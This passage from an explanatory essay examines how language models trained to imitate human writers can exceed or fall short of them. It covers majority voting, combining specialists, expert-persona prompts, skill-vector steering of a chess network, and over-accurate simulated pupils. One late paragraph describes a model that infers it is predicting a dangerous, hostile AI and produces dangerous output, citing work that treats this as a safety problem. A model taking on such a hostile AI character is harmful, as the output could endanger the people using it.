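The number of writers mattered because a writer who held a false belief kept repeating it. Suppose one writer in five knows which country someone comes from. With five writers, one on average will name the right country, and the other four may name four different ones, which leaves a five-way tie. With 100 writers, about 20 will name the right country. The other 80 answers will be scattered over the remaining countries, so if there are many countries, no wrong one is likely to get close to 20.

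Abreu and colleagues generated each writer's false beliefs randomly and independently. They point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always help. This is why they also studied models that draw on different writers for different subjects.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The classic result on voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies language models in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for what happens when errors are correlated. If $N$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

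$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6 independent ones, and a million are worth only 3.3. The internet supplies a huge number of voters, but extra voters soon stop helping if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Chess players certainly share some mistakes. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, and Maia predicts that people will play it until they are rated about 1500. When a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used a later version of Maia that takes a player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which the most likely move for the lowest-rated players is a blunder, meaning that it reduces the chance of winning by more than ten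 percentage points. In these positions, a vote among weak players would choose the blunder. Because the researchers searched for such positions, the total doesn't show how common they are. The success of the models trained on beginners suggests that beginners lose more games through scattered mistakes than a model that averages their moves could lose through shared ones.

In a small example from language, Badanin had a large language model describe the playing style in millions of chess games and trained a much smaller model to write similar descriptions. The smaller model always chose its most likely wording, which eliminated sampling noise. As a result, by one measure, it matched the larger model's typical claims more closely than a second sample from the larger model did. But about 4.5 per cent of its descriptions contradicted the game, for instance by mentioning a sacrifice that never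 happened, about the same rate as the larger model's. Choosing the most likely wording had removed the random variation but not the errors. Badanin reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent only by leaving the faulty descriptions out of the training data.

The evidence on popular misconceptions is mixed. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), language models gave wrong answers to 44.8 per cent of statements about autism, compared with 36.2 per cent for people. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite for psychology. Neither result isolates the effect of averaging, because post-training also changes what models say about such topics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

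A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the right answer was outvoted on about 14 per cent. These voters were models, not human writers, but a base model has the same problem when many of the people who wrote its training text share a misconception.

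Training a model further on its own majority answers doesn't solve this. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods that reward a model for agreeing with its most common answer to a question. If that answer is wrong and starts with a probability of at least 75 per cent, then with 32 samples per round it has at least a 98 per cent chance of still being the most common answer after ten rounds. The analysis covers training on one question alone, and training on other questions might still correct the mistake.

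Another approach is to give some votes more weight than others. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes a language model while estimating how reliable each labeller is, using only the record of who supplied which label. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, much like the clerk with occasional lapses. This can reduce the influence of careless labellers, but it is less suited to careful ones who have all learned the same falsehood, because their errors are not random and, from the labels alone, their agreement looks like reliability.

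### Why averaging does little for literary prose

In chess and in factual questions, people who are right tend to agree, while those who are wrong often make different mistakes. Literary prose is closer to the reverse, since good writers rarely produce the same sentence and a phrase that many writers would choose is often a cliché.

Suppose 100 writers complete the sentence "The rain came down". Thirty of them write "in sheets". The other 70 each write something different, and 20 of their endings are excellent. At temperature 1, a character trained on these endings has a 20 per cent chance of producing an excellent one. At temperature 0.5, the chance of "in sheets" rises from 30 to 93 per cent, and the chance of an excellent ending falls to 2 per cent. Near temperature 0, the character always writes "in sheets". The best of the 100 writers might produce an excellent ending most of the time,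 so the low temperature that lifted the chess models above their sources leaves this character far below the best writer it learned from.

The rain example favours the model in one respect, because the whole choice is a single short phrase. In a longer piece, good choices depend on one another. If half the writers would end a story with a wedding and half with a funeral, both endings may be good, but there is no average of the two. A program that always takes the most likely token starts with whichever opening words are slightly more common and continues from there, without comparing whole stories or following any writer's plan for the rest.

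Another, cruder problem is that long texts can fall into repetitive loops. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested ten models that had to keep writing up to a set length. It used five sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens before each draw, which, like a low temperature, favours the more probable tokens. At temperature 1, between 96 and 100 per cent of the texts looped. Six newer models did better, but 56 to 81 per cent of their texts still looped. Loops are probably less common when a model can stop at any point.

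Even in chess, averaging may suppress good moves that few people play. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, argue that a model trained on thousands of strong players tends to play safe, typical moves rather than rare but effective ones, and they compare this to the way language models flatten writing styles. They trained separate copies of a model on the games of individual grandmasters, then combined the best five, using a small network to choose among them during each game. Against Stockfish, the combination did better than any of the separate copies or models trained on pooled games. A chess player who loses some originality can still gain rating points by avoiding blunders, but avoiding mistakes may not be enough to keep a novel from being dull.

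Some parts of writing do resemble the chess case. Most writers spell most words correctly, and their mistakes differ from one writer to the next, so the most likely spelling is nearly always right. The same is true of grammar and well-known facts. A character sampled at low temperature can therefore make fewer such mistakes than any of the writers it learned from, though its words and images stay close to what most of them would have written.

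## Combining specialists: knowing more than any one writer

In error averaging, every writer contributes to every answer, but people write more about some subjects than others. A lawyer writes a lot about contracts and very little about encryption, so most of the text on contracts comes from people who understand them. A model that imitates this text can write like a lawyer on contracts and like a cryptographer on encryption, even if none of its source writers could do both. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes the same effect, in which a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. The drawback is that it also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer.

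### Who writes about what

The proof of the imitation bound at temperature 1 assumes that each writer supplies the same share of the text on every question. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write $g(i \mid x)$ for the probability that a piece of text on question $x$ comes from writer $i$, and this replaces the fixed share $1/k$ in the mixture that the model learns. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns two writers, $a$ and $b$. A perfect imitator can outscore both at temperature 1 only if

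$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is writer $a$'s expected reward on question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the test questions. The first bracket is how much better $a$ does on a question, and the second is how much more $a$ writes about it. On the whole, the writer who is better at a question must also write more about it.

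Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 50 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a character sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. If each writes half the text in each field, the character scores 50 per cent, as the earlier proof requires. If each writes only 20 per cent of the text in their own field, it scores 26 per cent, less than either expert.

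The theorem's condition is necessary but often not sufficient. If $C$ stands for the left-hand side, a little algebra gives the model's score as

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{R(f_a) + R(f_b)}{2} + \frac{C}{2}.$$

A positive $C$ therefore guarantees only that the model beats the two writers' average. To beat the better writer, $C$ has to exceed the gap between their scores, so a positive $C$ is enough only if the two are equally good overall. In the example, $C$ is 0.48 and there is no gap. If the lawyer had also studied cryptography and answered 80 per cent of its questions correctly, she would score 85 per cent overall. With the same shares of text, $C$ would still be positive, at 0.27, but the character would score 81 per cent, less than the lawyer, because a fifth of the legal text would come from a cryptographer who gets most of it wrong.

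In some subjects, the people who write the most are the least knowledgeable. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. In 2023 he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, and it listed them as fact.

When experts write more about a topic than other people do, this selection can make the right answer the most common one, even if most people share a misconception. Suppose ten doctors know the answer to a medical question and 90 other people all believe the same wrong answer. If everyone writes about it once, the wrong answer appears 90 times and the right answer 10 times. If each doctor instead writes about it ten times, the right answer appears 100 times to the wrong answer's 90, and a character at a temperature near 0 always gives the right answer.

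### Simulated specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with the same kind of invented facts they used for error averaging. They used about 54,500 facts about some 25,000 fictional people, places and things, and sorted these into 5,000 fields of expertise, or clusters, averaging about eleven facts each. Each simulated writer knew either 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, depending on the run, and knew some clusters much better than others.

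A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely the writers kept to their expertise. A writer who is right about a share $s$ of the facts in a cluster writes down each of his beliefs about it with probability $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$. A writer who knows nothing about a cluster therefore never mentions it at $\alpha = 1$, but at $\alpha = 0.8$ he writes down a fifth of his beliefs about it, which are all false.

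The researchers varied $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. When the writers are narrow specialists, the quality of the text varies greatly across that range. If a writer knows 1 per cent of the facts perfectly and is wrong about the rest, fewer than 5 per cent of his statements are true at $\alpha = 0.8$, because there are so many more subjects he knows nothing about. About half are true at $\alpha = 0.99$, and all are true at $\alpha = 1$.

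The model became more accurate as the writers kept more closely to what they knew. With enough such writers it reached high accuracy, although each knew only a small fraction of the facts. It needed many writers partly so that at least one of them would know each fact. If 100 writers each know a random 1 per cent of the facts, about 37 per cent of the facts are unknown to all of them, and the model can't recover those by selecting among the writers.

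Because the writers' false beliefs were again random, the experiment doesn't show how much selection would help against misconceptions that many people share.

### Questions that no single writer could answer

Unlike selection, which needs at least one writer who knows the answer, skill composition can work when no writer knows it, because the model joins facts that different writers know. In the fictional world of the experiments, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. If one writer knows only the first fact and another only the second, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

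In this experiment, the simulated writers stated only true facts. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, with 1 billion parameters, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 two-step statements, each joining two facts from the same field, to show the model what such statements look like. They then tested the model on nearly 65,000 two-step questions that joined facts from different fields. Except in the last row below, the model had to answer immediately, without first naming the place or person that linked the two facts.

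| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-step statements | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the linking place or person first | over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its mistakes came from failing to join them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step statements in training, but varying their phrasing made no difference. Writing down the link between the facts helped most. The researchers point out that this turns composition back into selection, because the model can first draw on a writer who knows where Glimmerhold died and then on one who knows who governs that place.

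They also offer a theory of when a model will learn to join facts. It could memorize every two-step statement, or it could store the single facts and a procedure for looking up one after another. They assume that training favours whichever takes less storage. On that assumption, the model learns the procedure if the two-step statements outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed amount of storage the procedure needs. This can happen when facts are densely connected within one field. If a writer knows of three people who died in a city and four facts about the city, those seven facts yield twelve two-step statements. Neither of two writers could make any of those statements if one knew only who died there and the other knew only about the city, so very narrow specialists provide few examples to learn from.

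The 80,000 two-step statements outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, so under the theory the procedure should be the more compact solution unless it is itself very large. But the model got about two-thirds of the questions wrong when it had to answer immediately. Although the theory is consistent with the finding that adding examples helps, real networks don't reliably find the more compact solution.

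Models do worse when the training text connects the facts less closely. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. When the two facts came in separate documents, the models recalled each one but combined them no better than chance, unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They did better when both facts appeared in the same document, or when one came from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala might then be asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly.

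Two specialists who have never read each other normally write in separate documents, so the failure is more relevant to them than the successes. But the training text may still help by combining other facts about the same people or places. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 99 per cent of single-fact questions about people whose facts the text never combined, but at most 2 per cent of two-step ones. A GPT-2 model answered up to 76 per cent of two-step questions about people whose facts the text did combine. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, similarly found that a standard network answered almost no two-step questions if the linking person or thing had appeared in no two-step training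 example. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the links in the test questions could also appear in training statements from a single field, which may be why their model did better than guessing.

Larger networks and more text help, though slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and most stayed near random guessing. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

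*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three much larger open models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When they answered immediately from memory, the models got 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions right and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more steps, even though they had learned every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, they got at least 94 per cent right for up to three steps. The best models now do better, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions of four or five steps without writing anything down. With most other models, a character who works through a problem in writing will combine specialists' knowledge far better than one who answers immediately.

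### Filling the gap between two people's experience

Cunningham's formal model shows in a simpler setting how a computer could answer a question that none of its sources can. Each question is a list of features. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer if present and subtracts the same amount if absent. People learn some of the answers from experience and write them down, and the computer learns to predict what they write.

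Suppose two gardeners grow the same crop, and both have harvested 11 kilos from plots they watered and fertilized. The first has also tried leaving out the fertilizer and got 9 kilos. The second has tried leaving out the water and got 7. Neither has left out both. A computer that learns from both can subtract 2 kilos for the fertilizer and 4 for the water, and predict a harvest of 5 kilos without either.

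Cunningham calls this interpolation. The prediction depends on the two effects adding together. If unfertilized plants die without water, the right answer is zero, and neither gardener's writing would show this. The gardeners could have reached the same prediction by sharing what they knew, so the computer does better than either gardener alone but no better than the two together.

The computer also depends on the gardeners writing only about what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if both wrote down guesses about every kind of plot, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each gardener on the plots that gardener had tried.

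In 2023, Cunningham had not found a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could, though he mentioned some tasks that probably nobody can do unaided, such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode. He also noted that GPT-3 performed fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02 per cent of its training text, and inferred that it could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.

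A model might also beat people by starting from better assumptions. Suppose astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, because astronomers don't expect one. A model more disposed to detect cycles could learn it from the same records. If a user asked where Venus would be on 16 June, the model would answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. If the user instead gave it the start of a record of Venus's observed position on that date, it would use the cycle to complete the record. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outdone people this way.

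The last mechanism in the essay is tacit knowledge. People can recognize persuasive writing even when they can't produce it or explain what makes it persuasive. A model that has learned to predict their judgments could be used to search for the text they would rate highest. This requires search or further training on top of imitation, so a base model that only continues text doesn't benefit.

### Breadth and depth

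The highest of Cunningham's four grades of superhuman performance requires the computer to beat, on each question, whoever answers that question best. He thinks imitation can easily reach the other three by reducing noise and combining expertise. One of those three is beating the best single person over all the questions. The character that scored 74 per cent on law and cryptography beat both writers over the whole test, but scored 16 points below the specialist in each field.

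At temperature 1, selection can't fully close that gap while the cryptographer still writes some of the legal text, and it can never raise the character's law score above the lawyer's. Even if the lawyer wrote all the legal text, the character would only match her 90 per cent score on law. The imitation bound still holds for each question separately, but no longer for the test as a whole.

In a real field, many specialists supply the text, so selection alone usually produces a character much less capable than the best of them. If 100 tax lawyers write equally about tax, and they average 80 per cent while the best scores 95, the character scores 80. A lower temperature can raise this score by removing their scattered mistakes, and might even make the character more reliable than the best tax lawyer. But if none of them has worked out how a new rule applies, a lower temperature won't produce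 the right answer, because it isn't in the text.

Composition could help a character advance in one field by using knowledge from another. A problem in cryptography might depend on a theorem that only number theorists know, and a character who made the connection would outperform every cryptographer on that problem. But someone must already have proved the theorem. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery.

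In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) expects models that learn from human judgment to match the best person at each task but rarely to do better, with exceptions like those Abreu and colleagues describe. He attributes recent discoveries by language models to training against the real world instead. If he is right about models that share existing knowledge, people gain most from them outside their own field, so lawyers should use them relatively more for medical questions and doctors relatively more for legal ones.

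## Prompting for a more capable character

Even if the training text contains a specialist's answers, other people's answers may far outnumber them. A user can try to make the model simulate the specialist by writing a prompt that implies she is the author. How much this helps depends on how strongly the prompt points to her and on whether the model is a base model or an assistant.

### How a prompt changes the likely author

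Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model's predictions as a mixture over possible authors. If $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is what comes next, and $z$ is everything about the author that the text doesn't state, such as beliefs, goals and mood, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

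The model weights what each kind of author would write by the probability that this kind of author wrote the prompt. If $z$ stands for the author's skill, Bayes' rule gives that probability:

$$p(z \mid c) \propto p(z)\, p(c \mid z).$$

Here $p(z)$ is the share of the training text written by authors at that skill level, and $p(c \mid z)$ is how likely such an author is to write the prompt.

Suppose top writers supply 1 per cent of the texts on a subject, and a cue, such as the layout of a leading journal, is 30 times more likely to appear in their work than in anyone else's. The cue raises the odds that the author is a top writer from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23 per cent, so the other writers still have more than three-quarters of the weight. If top writers are right 90 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, the accuracy of a character sampled at temperature 1 rises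 from about 40 to 52 per cent.

A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the top writers' share to 90 per cent. In practice, though, cues overlap. Most people who write in a journal's layout also have a university address, so adding the address gives the model little extra information.

The character's own words are also evidence of how capable it is. If top writers get the first step of a problem wrong 10 per cent of the time and other writers 60 per cent, one wrong first step cuts the top writers' share from 23 per cent to about 5 per cent. The rest of the character's answer is then likely to be just as poor.

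Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a huge number of people, and they find that a sample of someone's own dialogue identifies the speaker better. They studied ordinary conversation, not skill, but the same reasoning suggests that giving a base model the first lines of a good solution should improve its output more than adding the words "by an expert".

Early users of GPT-3 found that small changes of this kind could matter. *Janus' Simulators*, a commentary on janus's essay, retells its anecdote about a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. This may have been luck, since repeating the original prompt might also have produced a better answer. According to a preface to a selection of janus's work, janus also found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like the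 output of a Python sorting command. A plain request to sort the list might have led GPT-3 to simulate a person sorting by hand and making mistakes, so the best "author" to simulate for a task need not be a person.

### Changing a chess model's estimate of the players

Chess allows a more careful test because researchers can look for the model's estimate of the players' skill and then change it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games. The networks saw only the moves, but knowing how good the players are makes their next moves easier to predict.

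Karvonen trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from a network's internal activity whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger network but only 69.3 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from what the trained network had learned.

Karvonen next averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference, called a skill vector, is a direction in the network's activity that separates strong play from weak. Adding it should make the network continue a game as if the players were better, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Each version played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish. The table gives the larger network's share of the points, with a draw counting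 as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random moves acted like a bad prompt. When Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 games that began this way, it classified 99.4 per cent of them as played by weak players. That inference is sensible, since strong players don't open with random moves, but it made the network play badly for the rest of the game. The skill vector restored about half of the lost performance without teaching the network any chess. The strange positions themselves may account for some of the remaining loss.

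From a normal start, the vector added less than three points, and Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the true gain may be smaller. The average player in the training games was rated 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already above the network's ability. If so, the vector had little hidden skill to bring out, though reversing it could still suppress a lot.

### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

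Most users can't edit a network's activity, but they can begin a request with "You are an expert physicist". Experiments on whether this helps seem to conflict, largely because they compare the expert prompt with different baselines.

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz et al., 2023) found large differences in test scores between characters. The researchers gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain kind of person. It scored highest as an expert in the subject of the question, lower as an expert in a related subject and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one.

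In another test, ChatGPT described 196 car models in the words of different characters, and the cars' names were removed from the descriptions. An image-recognition program then tried to match photographs to the descriptions. It was right about 4 per cent of the time with the two-year-old character's descriptions and 54.9 per cent of the time with the 20-year-old's. The car mechanic's descriptions worked about twice as well as the ornithologist's.

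Vicuna also played ten rounds of a simple gambling game in which it had to learn which of two options paid better. Its winnings rose with the character's age up to 20 and did not change significantly between 20 and 60. Children in real experiments also explore more and earn less than adults.

These results show that a prompt can make a character worse and that an expert in the relevant subject does better than an expert in another, but not that an expert does better than the ordinary assistant. In the exam test, the supposedly neutral characters were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". All four are cues themselves, and two are explicitly cues for average ability.

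In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested nine open models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions, with and without a role in the prompt. Of the 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. No role did significantly better than the prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did better than those that didn't, but only by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

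Accuracy would rise a lot if someone could pick the best role for each question after seeing the results. That gain may not come from the roles, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the role in advance, and most were hardly better than choosing at random.

Later work has mostly agreed about factual questions. *Playing Pretend* (2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference for five of the six, while roles such as a toddler generally lowered accuracy. *Principled Personas* (2025) reported slightly more favourable results, with expert roles often helping or making no difference and occasionally hurting performance. Irrelevant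 details about the character, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered scores, even in the largest models tested.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that the effect of giving a model an expert role depends on the task. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent with no role to 68.0 with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 with a long one. In one case, a model without a role correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. When told it was a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3, though there is only one.

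On open-ended tasks, which another language model marked out of ten, the same kind of prompt raised scores in five categories, including writing, role-play, and science and engineering, where the gain was 0.60 points. Coding scores fell by 0.65. Hu and colleagues say the scientist's role made the answers more structured, which matched the marker's standard, but added no facts. So some of the gain reflects how expert the character seems.

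They also tested models trained on another model's written-out reasoning. Any role, relevant or not, improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science. An irrelevant role gives a model little information about an author's skill, and the researchers think the longer prompt triggered more of the reasoning these models had learned. All six models in the study were open and well behind the best available in late 2026, so the effects may not be the same size in stronger models.

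Conditioning explains why roles lower an assistant's accuracy more easily than they raise it. Suppose post-training has already put 90 per cent of the weight on the able writers of the earlier example, which makes the character right 85 per cent of the time. A cue that favours able writers by 30 to 1 raises this to just under 90 per cent, while an equally strong cue against them lowers it to about 52 per cent. Karvonen's chess network showed the same asymmetry in games that began from the normal starting position.

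An assistant may also not treat the prompt as evidence about its author in the way a base model does. According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the model's personality largely independent of the context and makes the model more inclined to treat words as instructions. "You are an expert physicist" is then a request to act like one. It is weak evidence about the author in any case, since experts seldom begin their papers with such a sentence.

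### Characters who know too much

If conditioning worked perfectly, a prompt for an ordinary person would produce a character who makes the mistakes that person would make. Post-trained models often give the character knowledge the person would not have instead.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) repeated classic psychology experiments with simulated participants who had different titles and surnames. One experiment asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. In several of the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most participants gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. The earlier models they tested didn't seem to have it, so they suspect that it comes from post-training that makes models more truthful.

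They also asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, partly on her fingers and toes, and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days. She sounds like a five-year-old, but her arithmetic, which is correct, is far too advanced for one.

Newer models still do this when the prompt gives little more than an age. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren who had answered questions about short texts. They asked the models for the answer a typical 10- to 11-year-old would give, and added that the student might not always be right.

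| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a pupil | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 as a pupil | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash as a pupil | 98.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |

The stronger models were worse at playing the pupils. The pupils' scores varied so widely, and the models' scores so little, that random guessing reproduced the pupils' spread better than any model did.

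Some of this may be another case of error averaging. If about 70 per cent of children get a question right, the most likely answer from a typical child is the right one, and the word "typical" in the prompt may lead the model to give that answer every time.

Balog and Bakken got closer to the real scores by limiting what the model could use. In their system, the model reads the text, keeps a small number of statements from it, and answers from those alone. The character now makes mistakes because it lacks information, so the model doesn't have to fake them.

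More detailed instructions also seem to help, at least with stronger models. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers practise with. Each prompt described what the child knew and misunderstood, and how the child reasoned. The researchers selected 130 conversations in which people had already found at least one departure from that description. In the two scenarios that used GPT-5.3, most departures involved the pupil knowing or working out too much. Because every selected conversation contained a departure, these figures don't show how often pupils depart from their descriptions overall.

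They then put the same teachers' questions to several models. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 repeated the failure 61.7 per cent of the time when it saw only the question, and 90 per cent when its instructions also included the conversation so far. A simulated pupil that passes a one-question test may therefore still fail in a lesson. More capable models generally failed less often, unlike in the reading test. A likely reason is that a strong model can follow a precise list of misconceptions, but has to work out for itself what "a typical 10-year-old" doesn't know. More reasoning didn't help, and in conversation GPT-5.5 failed slightly more often when set to reason at length.

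A convincing portrayal has to include the mistakes the person would make, not just the right number of them. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), every model was much better at solving maths problems than at giving students' wrong answers to them. One model solved 92.4 per cent of the problems but simulated the students correctly only 66.3 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that simulated novices also reasoned too smoothly and at too much length, with little of the hesitation in real students' transcripts. The paper suggests that the training text may be partly responsible, since textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the false starts.

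*HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports better results from asking a model to predict a particular learner's behaviour than from asking it to play a student. A pupil might think that driving somewhere at 30 miles an hour and back at 60 gives an average speed of 45. The right answer is 40, because the slower half takes twice as long. To predict the pupil's answer, a model needs to know both the correct method and where this pupil departs from it. Yudkowsky's actress is in the same position. The model's knowledge makes it better at predicting the pupil's answer, though worse at playing the pupil.

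### Asking for someone better than any author in the data

A prompt can raise the probability of a rare author, but under Bayes' rule an author whose prior probability is zero stays at zero. If a prompt calls for a physicist better than any who has ever written, the model has to either treat the text as someone else's writing or extrapolate from the physicists in its training data.

Extravagant praise in a prompt can make the character more confident and less competent. Serious physicists rarely introduce an answer as the work of "the most brilliant mind in history". Novelists, advertisers and cranks do so more often, and the most likely speaker is often a character in a story. Suppose specialists and cranks each write 1 per cent of the texts on a subject, but specialists use such language once in 100,000 texts and cranks once in 1,000. A text that contains such language is then 100 times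 as likely to come from a crank as from a specialist.

Prompting for a fictional genius has a similar problem, because a derivation in a novel only has to look right. A prompt that states the problem exactly and uses correct notation is less flattering, but cranks and novelists are less likely to have written it. There is little direct evidence that praise backfires. Hu and colleagues found that long descriptions of an expert lowered exam scores more than short ones, but the descriptions differed in length, not extravagance.

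A model might instead extrapolate, and Dearnaley expects it to do so a short distance beyond the best human writers. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer as a case of imitation going beyond its examples. This network learns from sequences of actions and the rewards that followed. When a user asks for a high reward, it can combine good parts of mediocre examples and do better than any of them. This requires training data that includes the rewards, as a chess record includes the winner's name. Most prose has no such record of its quality, though developers can add quality labels during training.

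Karvonen's experiment shows one way extrapolation can fail. Adding a moderate amount of the skill vector improved the network's play, but adding a very large amount made it produce illegal moves and random characters. The vector represents the difference between strong and weak players in the data. The difference between strong players and still better ones may lie in another direction. Because this network was probably weaker than its average source, the experiment couldn't test whether steering can produce a player better than the best source.

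Finally, the model may infer that the author is an AI. This is most likely when the prompt contains real evidence of ability, such as the first pages of a correct proof that no mathematician has found. A crank or a novelist could not have written those pages, and a human specialist probably didn't, which leaves an AI system as a plausible author.

Inferring that the author is an AI could raise the character's performance, if the model has learned that such systems solve hard problems. It could also lower performance, because much of what people have written about AI describes older and weaker systems, and a model that takes one of those for the author will reproduce its mistakes. Other texts describe machines that are brilliant and hostile. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a safety problem, because a model that predicts what a dangerous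 AI would write may produce something dangerous. The paper recommends prompts that make the model more likely to infer a human author, but this rules out characters more capable than any person could plausibly be.

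## Quantity, quality and selection of the training text

Developers need a great deal of training text, more now than in 2023, but they also select it automatically on a huge scale. The text they select isn't always what a reader would call good writing. The LessWrong argument for mediocre characters, however, depends on the claim that developers need too much text to select it for quality, so ordinary internet writing outweighs everything else.

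### How little of the text is great writing

Training minimizes the average penalty over all tokens, so a token from *Middlemarch* counts as much as one from a hotel review. Unless developers intervene, each source influences the model in proportion to its number of tokens.

Novels supply few of the training tokens. LibGen is an online library of pirated books that some developers have used for training. It holds about 66,000 works of fiction published before 2000 and 680,000 published since, according to figures cited in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). The table assumes 130,000 tokens per book and compares the books with the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, a 2024 model, and the 33 trillion that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports for the larger of its two models.

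| | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion | Share of 33 trillion |
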